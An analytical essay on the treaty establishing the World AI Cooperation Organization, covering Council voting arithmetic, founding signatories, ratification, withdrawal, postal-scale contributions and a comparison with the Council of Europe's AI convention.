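The table shows how many votes the Council needs to adopt a decision when consensus fails and nobody abstains. Fractions are rounded up because 25 of 38 members is slightly less than two thirds.

| Members | Quorum | Votes to adopt if only a quorum attends | Votes to block if only a quorum attends | Votes to adopt if all members vote | Votes to block if all members vote |
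|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 7 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 9 | 26 | 13 |

With 38 members, the organization can therefore make a decision with the votes of 18, which is less than half. Any organization with these two rules can act on the votes of about 44 percent of its members, because two thirds of two thirds is four ninths.

The number falls when fewer members attend, and some members are probably more likely to miss meetings than others. A country with a small foreign ministry and no embassy staff who follow AI may find it hard to send a delegate to Shanghai. Paying for travel or letting delegates vote by video would help those countries more than a promise of equality would.

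Opponents can also stop a decision by staying away. If 13 of the 38 members are absent, the 25 who remain are too few for a quorum. The same 13 could instead block the decision by voting against it when everybody votes. Twelve opponents could not stop it either way, provided that all the other members attended and voted for the draft.

### When members abstain

Magliveras gives lower figures for two of these cases. He writes that any 13 members could carry a decision if WAICO had 29 members, and that one vote would be enough if it had three.

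Neither figure holds if every member present votes for or against. With 29 members the quorum is 20, and a 13–7 vote is 65 percent in favor, just short of two thirds. With three members the quorum is two, and a 1–1 vote is a tie.

Both figures can be correct if some members present abstain and their abstentions do not count. If one of the 20 members abstains, 19 are voting, and 13 votes are enough. If one of the two members abstains, the other casts the only vote and wins unanimously.

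Magliveras reports no definition of "present and voting" in the Agreement. The UN General Assembly's rules define the phrase as covering members who vote for or against, so those who abstain are treated as not voting. Many other organizations use the same definition, and a lawyer would probably read Article 7 that way unless its text or the Council's rules provided otherwise.

Whether abstentions count can decide the outcome of a dispute. In April 2021, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons. The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. Supporters cast 85 percent of the votes for and against. If abstentions had counted, their share would have been 64 percent, and the decision would have failed to reach the required two-thirds majority.

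If WAICO follows the usual practice of not counting abstentions as votes, however, a Council of 29 could also make a decision with fewer than 13 votes. With 20 members present, 19 could abstain and the last could decide alone. That is unlikely, but many members often abstain when a dispute divides powerful countries and they prefer not to offend either side. The International Labour Organization's constitution guards against this problem by making a vote void if fewer than half of the delegates attending cast a vote, and a similar minimum would suit WAICO.

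### A Council of three

The Agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the first Council could be very small. China has ratified it. The state news site Vesti.ru reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted the Agreement and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China (*Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026).

If one more state followed and the Council met at once, China and Russia could form a quorum and take a decision with their two votes, even if the third member were absent. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then become a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat the purpose of creating an international organization. His worry is sound, although a decision by one vote, the figure he gives, would require an abstention.

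The timing matters because the first sessions will probably choose the head of the Secretariat and adopt the rules of procedure. Members that join later could change the rules, but if consensus failed, they would need a two-thirds majority.

The founders of the Global Green Growth Institute, an organization in Seoul that advises developing countries, anticipated this problem. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute* let states that had signed but not yet ratified vote at the first session of its assembly and serve on its council. They lost that right at later sessions. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC reports a comparable clause for WAICO, but the first Council could admit the other signatories as observers and put off permanent appointments until more had ratified. This would slow China down somewhat, but it would make it easier to believe that the other members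 had helped to design the organization.

### One vote for the strongest member

Even on a full Council, China would stand unusually far above the other members. It proposed WAICO, drafted its treaty and hosts it. Xinhua reports that China's core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, and that Xi called the founding of WAICO a major move by China. The other members are joining largely to get technology and training that China can provide.

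Formal equality does not remove that kind of influence. The legal scholar Richard Steinberg argued in 2002 that the United States and Europe dominated world trade negotiations even though decisions were made by consensus, because they drafted the proposals and could leave weaker countries worse off for rejecting the result. In a 2006 study of the UN Security Council, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent on average while it held one of the rotating seats. The United States evidently valued poor countries' votes, though the study does not prove that the aid changed any of them. A Council member waiting for Chinese computing equipment might keep quiet without any explicit pressure.

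The host government can also keep delegates from attending in person by refusing them visas. Host governments usually promise in a headquarters agreement to admit delegates. The United States has such an agreement with the UN, but in 2025 it refused a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who had to address the General Assembly by video. At WAICO, a refused visa could also leave the Council without a quorum.

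The known voting rules, however, give China no privileges. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China has about 26 percent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75 percent, so China can block them on its own. In WAICO it would have one of 38 votes. The geographical condition on the Chairperson, the requirement to seek consensus and the consultation principle offer some further protection.

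The Völkerrechtsblog essay argues that equality in an organization's plenary organs gives countries of the Global South leverage and can prevent technologically advanced states from dominating AI governance. This is right about decisions those countries want to block but less convincing about what they want to obtain, because 37 members could vote for a shared computing centre and still have no way to make China supply the chips.

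China would need allies to control the Council, and an earlier UN vote gives a rough idea of how many it has. In April 2022 the General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council. Of the 37 states on SESEC's list, 15 voted against the suspension, including China and Russia themselves. Others, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa, abstained. If the same 15 voted together in WAICO, they could block any decision, since that takes only 13 votes, but they would be 11 short of the 26 needed to adopt one in a full Council. A vote about Russia is an imperfect guide to votes about AI, but it suggests that China could usually block decisions it disliked and would have to persuade countries that do not habitually side with it to adopt the ones it wanted.

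Those countries could organize too. The 13 African states on SESEC's list are just enough to block a decision when all 38 members vote. They could agree on a position before each Council session, as African governments do before UN meetings. But if one of them abstained and the other 25 members all supported a draft, it would pass by 25 votes to 12.

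## Joining, entry into force and withdrawal

The balance of votes in the Council depends on which states join. Article 10 opens membership to all states, and Magliveras finds no criteria or requirements in it. An applicant does not need an AI industry, a national AI law or a particular form of government. However, a state that has not signed the Agreement can accede only with the Council's approval.

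### Membership without a test of values

Unlike WAICO, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which now works within the OECD, required applicants to endorse the values in the OECD's AI recommendation or a similar set of principles, according to an older GPAI page. A minister or an authorized ambassador signed the letter of intent, and a steering committee assessed the application against criteria. Even with the endorsement requirement, the partnership has grown to 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

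The absence of criteria makes it easy to apply to WAICO, but it also gives a rejected state fewer grounds for objecting. In 1948, when the Soviet Union and the Western powers were blocking each other's candidates for UN membership, the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to six, that a member could not make its consent depend on conditions missing from the UN Charter. The Charter requires, among other things, that an applicant be "peace-loving", while Article 10 apparently sets no conditions. An applicant could argue that "open to all states" means the Council may check only whether it is a state. Members opposed to admitting it would reply that a power to approve is pointless without a power to refuse. If the Council's ordinary voting rule applies, 13 votes in a full Council of 38 would be enough to refuse.

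The word "states" also excludes some important candidates. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but no government on SESEC's list of members recognizes it as a state. Kosovo would be a harder case, because Malaysia recognizes it and Serbia, Russia and China do not. The European Union is an organization, so it could not join WAICO, although it signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. It could at most be an observer.

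### The founding members

The table shows the 37 signatories that SESEC lists, by region and date:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
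| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

The first column matches an independent count. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) mentions 12 Asian and 10 African signatories and names six others, including Russia. These add up to 28 of the 29 signatories, and the article omits Nicaragua.

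The later eight countries signed the agreement, so they still have to ratify it. SESEC is wrong that they acceded, because Fudan University identifies who signed for each of them: ministers for Brunei and Togo, a chargé d'affaires for Vietnam, and ambassadors for the other five. Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven the next day.

By 9 November, China was counting 38 founding members. Neither the foreign ministry's statement, as 曹 and 孙 report it, nor *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, names the thirty-eighth member.

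It is also unclear whether the Agreement defines "founding member", the title that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives to states when they sign. By contrast, the treaty of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank required founding members to appear on a list, sign by the end of 2015 and complete ratification by the end of 2016, and it gave them 600 extra votes. Magliveras and SESEC report no such deadline or privilege at WAICO, where the title so far seems to be honorary.

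The signatories on SESEC's list match the Shanghai Cooperation Organization better than BRICS, the group of large emerging economies whose leaders issued a statement on AI governance in 2025. Nine of the ten states that belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization in 2025 have signed; India has not. Egypt, which like India belongs to BRICS, is not on the list either. Magliveras, however, cites a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS.

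### Who has stayed out

Most of the governments at the Shanghai conference left without signing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) puts attendance at 102 countries and international organizations, compared with 29 signatures. The countries missing from SESEC's list include the G7 and EU countries, South Korea, Singapore and all the Gulf Arab monarchies except Oman.

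Few of the absent governments seem to have publicly explained why. Magliveras suggests that some will never be interested because they already have binding rules, citing the EU's AI Act. That can't be the whole explanation, since Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed national AI laws in late 2025 and then signed the Agreement.

The EU's difficulty is more about who may make commitments. Under EU law, a member state may not take on international obligations by itself if they could affect common EU rules. France could send an observer to WAICO or perhaps join its training projects, but it could not freely agree with China and Brazil on how to test high-risk AI systems, because the AI Act already covers that. The EU would have to coordinate the position of any member state that joined.

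The obstacle for the United States is political. It has rejected even the UN's process on AI and is building its own group around secure supply chains. India has a disputed border with China and competes with it to speak for developing countries on technology, which probably explains much of India's absence. However, joining WAICO does not require a country to choose sides. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia signed the Agreement while belonging to the Global Partnership on AI.

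### Three ratifications

Article 15 of the Agreement requires only three ratifications for entry into force, about 8 percent of the 38 founding members. If a treaty has no rule on when it takes effect, and the negotiating states have not agreed one in some other way, Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires all of them to consent to be bound first. Under that default, a delay in one parliament could hold up every other state.

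| Treaty | Opened for signature | Condition for entry into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Intellectual Property Organization | July 1967 | ten states from one existing union and seven from another | 33 months |
| Advisory Centre on WTO Law | November 1999 | 20 ratifications and a minimum sum in contributions | 19 months |
| UN high seas treaty | September 2023 | 60 ratifications | almost 28 months |
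| International Organization for Mediation | May 2025 | three ratifications | three months |

The closest precedent is the last treaty in the table, that of the International Organization for Mediation. China also proposed this organization, which helps governments settle disputes and has its headquarters in Hong Kong. The treaty was in force by the end of August 2025, and the organization opened that October. China evidently found that the treaty's threshold of three worked, and used it again.

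Chinese officials do not appear to have explained the number, but Economic Daily argues that cooperation on governing AI must start soon and move quickly because AI develops so fast and affects so much. It praises China for ratifying within four months. A low threshold prevents rivals from delaying the organization by persuading a few signatories to withhold ratification.

Magliveras accepts that the number should guarantee an early start, but he writes that WAICO's future "will be in the balance" if ratifications and accessions do not increase substantially, and that some members may think about leaving. A Council of three could also make decisions with very few votes.

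The treaty for the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which gives developing countries legal help in trade disputes, had a more cautious design. It also had 29 signatories, but it could not take effect until 20 had ratified it and their contributions reached a set amount. The centre therefore opened with a broad membership and enough money to pay its lawyers. WAICO has no reported funding condition, and its founders may be relying on China to cover early costs. That would let it open quickly, but the other members would have a weaker claim to have built the organization together.

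### China's ratification

The Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress, which does most of the legislature's work between its yearly sessions, voted to ratify the Agreement on 6 November 2026. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the vote among many others at the same meeting.

That vote completed the main step inside China. To become bound internationally, a state normally deposits a formal document, called an instrument of ratification, with the treaty's depositary. In China, the president signs the instrument and the foreign minister countersigns it. None of the Chinese reports on the vote mentions a deposit.

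Weeks can pass between the two steps. China's legislature approved the UN high seas treaty on 28 October 2025, and China deposited its instrument 48 days later, on 15 December, as Huanqiu's *中国交存《海洋生物多样性协定》批准书* (2025) reports. The same interval would put the WAICO deposit on 24 December 2026. China could also deposit much sooner, because it is probably the depositary itself and would only have to file the document in Beijing.

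### Russia's acceptance

China appears to be the depositary, based on Russia's decree accepting the Agreement. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed the decree, according to Vesti.ru, and it instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify China of the acceptance. A state would normally send this notice to the depositary.

Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, uses 批准 ("ratify") in the headline of *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), but the decree it quotes uses 接受 ("accept"). Under international law, acceptance has the same effect as ratification when a treaty allows it, so Russia's acceptance should count towards the three required. The two differ in Russian law, where ratification goes through parliament but the government can accept some treaties alone.

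Russia's law on treaties requires parliament to ratify when an international organization's decisions would be legally binding on Russia, or when Russia transfers some of its powers to the organization. By using a decree, the government implied that neither condition applies to WAICO. This supports the view that WAICO's standards will be recommendations, but it is not conclusive, because a government may choose a reading of a treaty that lets it avoid a slower procedure.

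### Is the Agreement in force?

As far as the public record shows, the Agreement was not in force in early December 2026. China and Russia had approved it, but at least one more state had to do so before it could take effect. Some governments can approve a treaty by cabinet decision or presidential decree, so a third approval could come with little warning. Many treaties set a waiting period after the last required state deposits its approval (120 days for the high seas treaty), though Magliveras mentions no such period in Article 15.

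Until then WAICO has no members and no legal personality. China can prepare offices in Shanghai and pay its own officials to work on the project, but nobody can sign a lease or hire staff in WAICO's name.

### What signatories owe in the meantime

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has already consented to be bound has the same duty while it waits for the treaty to take effect, unless the wait becomes unreasonably long. Some founding members, such as South Africa, never joined the Vienna Convention, but lawyers generally regard this rule as customary law that applies to them anyway.

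Courts have occasionally enforced the principle behind it. In December 1993, the European Union imposed a 4.9 percent duty on gearboxes from a General Motors factory in Austria, days before a treaty that prohibited such duties took effect. An EU court annulled the duty in 1997. The court reasoned that the EU had already approved the treaty and that good faith prevented it from undermining the treaty before it took effect.

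The Article 18 duty not to defeat a treaty's purposes is easier to breach when the treaty contains a precise promise, such as a ban on customs duties. The Agreement's purposes are so general that few acts would defeat them. A signatory does not yet have to pay contributions, attend meetings or change its laws. Kenya could buy all its AI from American companies, or join the American supply-chain group, without breaching Article 18. A promise to another government never to share AI technology with any WAICO member would be harder to reconcile with Article 18, because a state that kept it could hardly take part in WAICO's work.

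A signatory that changes its mind can end even this duty by sending a letter. The United States did so in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, and Russia did the same in 2016. Neither had ratified the treaty, so neither had to follow its withdrawal procedure.

### Reservations, disputes and amendments

Magliveras and SESEC do not report clauses on any of these subjects. If the Agreement has none, general treaty law supplies most of the missing rules.

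A reservation is a statement by which a state changes or excludes the legal effect of part of a treaty for itself. Brazil, for example, might declare when it ratifies that no standard adopted by the Council will affect Brazilian law. Under the Vienna Convention, an organization's competent organ must normally accept any reservation to its founding treaty. In WAICO that organ would be the Council, which does not exist yet. For such cases, the UN's International Law Commission proposed in 2011 that a reservation should count as accepted if no signatory objects within twelve months.

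China seems to have made no reservation, since the decision printed by Beijing Daily only ratifies the Agreement. China usually opts out of treaty clauses that let another party take it to the International Court of Justice, so the absence of an opt-out suggests that the Agreement has no such clause. If so, members would have to negotiate over disputes, or agree on a court or arbitrator after a dispute had begun.

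The most awkward gap concerns amendments. By default, an amendment to a treaty does not bind a party that rejects it. That can work for an extradition treaty, but a Council cannot easily apply different voting rules to different members. Founding treaties therefore often let a large majority amend the text for everyone. The UN Charter requires two thirds of the members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. If the Agreement has a similar rule, a member that strongly objected to an amendment might have no remedy except to leave.

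### Leaving under Article 17

A member withdraws by giving written notice and naming a departure date at least one year after the notice. Magliveras mentions no requirement to give reasons and no minimum period of membership. Under the Paris climate agreement, by contrast, a party cannot give notice until three years after the agreement takes effect for it.

Serbia is a realistic example because it is a candidate to join the EU. New EU members must remove conflicts between their earlier treaties and EU law, and Poland had to leave a Central European free trade area when it joined in 2004. Serbia would not necessarily have to leave WAICO, particularly if WAICO's standards turned out to be voluntary. If it did have to leave, it could easily give a year's notice during the long gap between finishing EU negotiations and becoming a member.

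During that year, Serbia would presumably remain a full member, with a vote in the Council and financial obligations. Under the Vienna Convention, it could also cancel the notice before the withdrawal took effect, unless the Agreement provides otherwise.

Leaving does not cancel obligations that a member has incurred under the Agreement, such as unpaid contributions, but these can be hard to collect. When the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after giving notice, it still had more than $200 million in unpaid dues, and the WHO had no practical way to make it pay.

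Withdrawals would not automatically close WAICO, even if fewer than three members remained. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number required for it to enter into force, unless the treaty says otherwise.

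## What members must do and pay

A member that leaves must still pay its debts, and paying money is also the clearest obligation of current members. Magliveras and SESEC describe no clause that governs how a member builds, sells, buys or regulates AI.

### The duties, clause by clause

In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a duty and "should" makes a recommendation. Verbs such as "promote" and "encourage" commit a state to very little, because almost any effort satisfies them. The subject of the sentence also matters. "Members shall report accidents" would bind a member such as Kenya, whereas "the Organization shall promote safe AI" would bind only WAICO.

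In Magliveras's paraphrase, "shall" appears mostly in rules about how WAICO runs: the Council shall make the decisions, its plenary session shall elect the Chairperson, and the Agreement shall enter into force after three ratifications. The provisions on AI use softer verbs and describe WAICO's work.

| Article | Content | Who must act | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Narrow the AI divide, address risks, align standards, encourage open source | WAICO | Aims and tasks; no duty on a single member |
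| 6 | Elect a Chairperson "with due regard" to geography | Members in the Council | They must consider geography but remain free to choose |
| 7 | Exhaust every effort at consensus before voting | Members in the Council | Firm condition |
| 9 | Pay a yearly contribution | Each member | Firm duty; amount still open |
| 9 | Accept outside money only if it leaves WAICO's purposes intact | The Council | Firm limit |
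| 17 | Give at least a year's written notice and settle debts | A departing member | Firm duty |

Magliveras describes paying contributions in full as an obligation under the Agreement, though he does not quote the verb in the relevant clause. A departing member could hardly owe money if paying it had been optional.

### Privileges and immunities

A founding treaty usually also requires members to respect the organization's privileges and immunities, which are exemptions from national law. For example, police cannot search its offices without permission, and nobody can sue its staff over their official work. This duty may be in one of the articles that Magliveras does not discuss, or the members may leave it to a separate agreement.

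Malaysia, a founding member, was once in a dispute over such an immunity. In 1995 Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who investigated threats to the independence of judges for the UN, criticized the handling of some Malaysian lawsuits in a magazine interview. Several companies sued him for defamation, and Malaysian courts let the cases proceed. In 1999 the International Court of Justice advised, by 14 votes to one, that he was immune for what he had said. It also advised, by 13 votes to two, that Malaysia should have told its courts so. A WAICO expert who told a reporter that a company's chatbot leaked medical records would want the same protection. But immunity can leave victims without a remedy. If WAICO recommended a faulty diagnostic tool, patients harmed by the tool might be unable to sue WAICO.

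Some members would have to change their national law to grant these immunities. In Kenya and South Africa, a minister can usually grant them under an existing act. This may be the only change to national law that the Agreement requires, and it would concern WAICO's staff and property.

China would have further duties as host. After Egypt made peace with Israel, Arab governments wanted to move a regional office of the World Health Organization out of Alexandria. The International Court of Justice advised in 1980 that Egypt and the WHO had to consult each other in good faith and allow reasonable time for any move. By the same reasoning, China and WAICO would have to consult each other and allow reasonable time before closing or moving WAICO's offices in Shanghai.

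### No known duty to regulate, report or test

Neither Magliveras nor SESEC mentions a clause that requires members to pass an AI law, file reports, test systems or admit inspectors. According to SESEC, WAICO is to build capacity through policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research. A member could join all of these without changing its AI rules, and could apparently decline any of them.

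A member that has no AI regulator, does not disclose accidents and lets its ministries buy untested software would not breach any clause described in the published accounts, as long as it pays its contribution. Those accounts describe no power to suspend or expel a member. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the other parties can unanimously suspend or end a treaty in relation to a state that materially breaches it, but a state that only neglects an organization's purposes has probably not breached the treaty.

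If a member used a WAICO course to plant spyware on the trainees' computers, it would be sabotaging the cooperation it had agreed to, and the other members could reasonably call that a breach of its duty to act in good faith. They can respond to ordinary neglect only by political means, such as leaving the member out of a project or voting against its candidate for the chair.

### How the postal scale works

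Under Article 9, the Council sets members' yearly contributions on an agreed scale, based on their contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union (UPU). Each class is worth a number of units, from 50 for the highest class to one for the lowest, with an extra class of half a unit for the least developed countries. Magliveras counts ten ordinary classes. The organization calculates each member's contribution by dividing the amount it needs by the total number of units and multiplying the result by the member's units.

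Most of the UN system uses a scale that starts from each country's national income. In the Universal Postal Union (UPU), a country instead chooses its class, so its number of units reflects what its government was willing to pay as well as its wealth. A member may ask for a lower class under Article 151 of the rules printed in the UPU's *Decisions of the 2023 Riyadh Extraordinary Congress* (2024).

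Magliveras finds it unclear why WAICO's founders picked this model, but precedent is a likely reason. The 1899 treaty that created the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague divided the cost of the court's office among states in the postal union's proportions, and its 1907 successor kept the rule. China belongs to that court, and its treaty lawyers would know the formula. Using an existing formula also saves a new organization from negotiating a scale from nothing.

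Because WAICO borrows the Universal Postal Union's scale, a government that moved to a lower class to save on its postal dues could also pay less to WAICO. The union revises its rules at its congresses, most recently in its *Decisions of the 2025 Dubai Congress* (2025), and Magliveras leaves open whether WAICO's scale would automatically follow such changes.

### China, Brazil and Lesotho: an illustration

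WAICO's own scale does not exist yet, so these figures only illustrate the method. Assume China is in the 50-unit class and Brazil is in the 25-unit class. Lesotho is on the UN's list of least developed countries, so it qualifies for half a unit. Together the three have 75.5 units. If they had to raise $7.55 million, each unit would cost $100,000.

| Country | Assumed units | Bill on the postal scale | Same total on the UN's 2025–2027 scale |
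|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50 | $5,000,000 | about $7,050,000 |
| Brazil | 25 | $2,500,000 | about $497,000 |
| Lesotho | 0.5 | $50,000 | about $350 |

The last column uses the three countries' shares of the UN's regular budget, which are 20.004 percent for China, 1.411 percent for Brazil and 0.001 percent for Lesotho. China pays about 20,000 times as much as Lesotho at the UN, but could pay at most 100 times as much on the postal scale.

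The choice of class matters a great deal in the middle of the scale. If China were also in the class of 25, it and Brazil would each pay about $3.74 million, although China's economy is several times larger.

A flat scale is hard on the poorest members even when the budget is small. Suppose WAICO had 38 members and needed $20 million a year from them. If China had 50 units and the other 37 members averaged five each, the total would be 235 units and Lesotho would owe about $42,500. That is more than its share of the UN's regular budget for 2026, which is roughly $35,000. Lesotho could still gain more than it paid if WAICO trained even a few of its engineers.

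Article 9 allows for a correction. According to Magliveras, the Council could take members' economic development and capacity to pay into account. Because this is optional, Lesotho could argue for a discount but would have no right to one. The Council might, for instance, reduce the half unit to a tenth or ask China to accept more than 50 units.

### Members that fall behind

Some members will probably struggle to pay. In January 2022 eight countries lost their votes in the UN General Assembly because they owed at least two full years of contributions. Four of them have since signed the WAICO Agreement: Iran, the Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Venezuela. Iran blamed American sanctions for making it hard to transfer the money. It recovered its vote after South Korea paid the debt from frozen Iranian funds.

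Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a country that falls too far behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can waive the penalty if the country cannot pay for reasons beyond its control. Magliveras mentions no equivalent in the Agreement. The Council could put payment plans in the financial regulations, but it would be difficult to take away a vote that the treaty grants without a clause in the treaty allowing it.

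### Gifts from governments, companies and individuals

Article 9 also lets WAICO accept contributions or assistance from governments, international organizations, corporations, individuals and other entities. This support needs the Council's approval and may not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes, objectives or functions. "Assistance" seems to cover help in kind, such as computers, cloud services or engineers lent by a company.

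If a chip company offered $10 million on condition that WAICO stop studying the safety of its products, the Council would have to refuse the gift because it would restrict one of WAICO's functions. A gift without such a condition is harder to judge. If Huawei donated a computing centre for training courses in Africa, the courses would serve WAICO's purposes, but the trainees would also learn on Huawei's chips and software and might buy them later. Thirteen members could block the gift if all 38 voted, but a government that needs the courses has little reason to vote against it.

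Magliveras presumes that "governments" in this clause means those of non-members. That reading is natural, since members' own contributions appear separately, but it could exempt members' voluntary gifts, where a safeguard matters most. If China gave WAICO $50 million on top of its yearly contribution, the gift might need no approval under Article 9. Reading "governments" to include those of members acting as donors fits the purpose of the two conditions better. The Council could settle the question by requiring approval for every voluntary gift.

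### Dependence on a few donors

Gifts can shift an organization's work without changing its stated purposes, as they did at the WHO. By the early 2020s, members' assessed contributions covered less than a fifth of its budget, and donors had reserved most of the rest for causes they chose, such as polio. The polio money served the WHO's purposes, so a rule like WAICO's would not have excluded it. In 2022 the members agreed to raise assessed contributions to half of the core budget by about 2030, largely to gain more control over priorities.

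A large assessed contribution can also give a member leverage. The United States was paying 22 percent of UNESCO's budget in 2011, when it stopped paying because UNESCO had admitted Palestine. UNESCO had to freeze hiring and cut programmes. One advantage of the flat postal scale is that it limits this leverage. In the $20 million example, China would pay about 21 percent, close to the UN's 22 percent cap on any one member's share.

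But low assessed contributions probably mean a small budget, and computing centres are expensive. WAICO would then need gifts, and few of its members are rich enough to give much. American technology companies are also unlikely to donate while their government is building a rival group. The main donors could therefore be the Chinese government and Chinese companies, which would hardly count as independent sources.

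China can also help members without giving WAICO any money. *From Shanghai to the World*, an article published by CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists WAICO's launch and the 5,000 AI training places for developing countries as results of the same conference. But China distributes the places, so a member hoping for 50 of them might hesitate to oppose China even if WAICO's accounts were balanced.

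Some dependence on a generous host is hard to avoid at the start, and it is better than having no money for courses. Fairly ordinary safeguards would help. The Council could publish every gift, limit the share that may come from donors in any one country, and put most gifts into a common fund that all members control.

### Revenue from projects

The third source of money is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". Magliveras takes this to mean that WAICO may charge members, non-members or other organizations for services. It might test a hospital's diagnostic software for a fee, or run a course that another organization pays for. The UPU similarly charges for some products and services, and its members pay separately for the specialized cooperatives they use.

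Fees can make an organization less dependent on governments. The World Intellectual Property Organization gets more than 90% of its income from fees, mostly from companies that file international patent and trademark applications. But a fee also gives the organization a financial interest in the transaction. If WAICO took a commission on sales through its matching platform, it would earn more when the Tanzanian government bought an expensive system than when it adopted a free one. A flat fee for using the platform would avoid this.

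### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI takes the opposite approach and mainly covers what a state must do within its own legal system. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 states and is separate from the EU.

| Question | WAICO Agreement, as reported | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| National measures on AI | none required | laws or other measures that protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
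| People affected by AI | no rights | remedies, and enough information to contest significant decisions |
| Risk | a collective purpose | continuing assessment and mitigation, with testing where appropriate |
| Supervision | none reported | at least one independent and effective oversight mechanism |
| Reports | none reported | within two years of joining, then periodically |
| Notice to leave | at least one year | about three months |

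Under the convention, a government that uses AI to decide who receives disability benefits, for example, must assess the system's risks to people's rights, document how the system is used, and give a person whose benefits it stops a real chance to complain. It must also consider whether to ban uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. Phrases such as "where appropriate" leave a good deal to each state, but a government that did nothing would be in breach.

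The convention has large exceptions. It does not cover national defence, and it lets a party exempt activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

Private companies are the most disputed case. Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it may apply the same rules or choose different measures that address the risks. A bank could therefore face detailed duties for its loan software in one country and only general consumer law in another. Critics of the draft, including the EU's data protection supervisor, wanted firmer rules for companies.

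The convention's supervisory body, a conference of the parties, also cannot fine a government that breaks the rules. It discusses the reports and helps to settle disputes. In practice, the pressure on governments to comply comes from publicity, national courts and, for the Council of Europe's members, the European Court of Human Rights, which can hear complaints under a separate treaty.

### Ratification, and Georgia's two signatures

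The Official Journal of the European Union (2026) printed the convention on 13 May 2026, two days before the EU ratified it. It takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention does not appear to have been in force in early December 2026.

Georgia signed the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024 and, Fudan University reports, signed the WAICO Agreement in July 2026. The two commitments are compatible. If Georgia ratified both, it could use WAICO's platform to find software for assessing benefit claims, and the convention would require it to give claimants a way to challenge the results. Georgia would have to refuse any supplier that would not provide the necessary documentation.

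### The case for light duties

China's argument begins with the under-representation of developing countries in AI governance, which Economic Daily describes as serious. The newspaper also describes governance as fragmented and far behind the technology. Heavy membership obligations could keep developing countries out. Lesotho can send a delegate and pay a modest bill, but would struggle to staff a testing laboratory or write detailed reports on every public use of AI.

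The number of signatures gives this argument some support. WAICO gathered 38 founding members in under four months. Magliveras notes that after almost two years, fewer than half of the eligible states had signed the Council of Europe's convention. The comparison somewhat overstates WAICO's success, because every state in the world may join it and only about a fifth have signed.

Governments can also add obligations to a treaty that starts with few. The 1985 treaty on the ozone layer mainly required research and the exchange of information, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts in the chemicals that were destroying the layer. The Council of Europe's AI convention also allows for additions, and its preamble describes the convention as a framework that further agreements may supplement. WAICO's members could agree on stricter rules later, once more of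 them have the engineers to apply those rules.

Even demanding treaties do not always change what governments do. In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared the human rights records of 166 countries over almost four decades and found that those that had ratified the main treaties often behaved no better than those that had not. In 2009 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that ratification did help, most of all in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, because citizens and courts there had both a reason and some freedom to use the treaties. Several of WAICO's members are countries of this kind, but the Agreement gives their citizens nothing similar to use.

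### The case against

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments often comply with treaties because they have promised roughly what they would have done anyway. A treaty that requires little of its members will therefore have an excellent compliance record, but that record will be weak evidence that the treaty changed their behavior. If all 38 founding members pay their contributions and attend the Council, that will be evidence that WAICO works as an organization, but not that anybody's AI has become safer.

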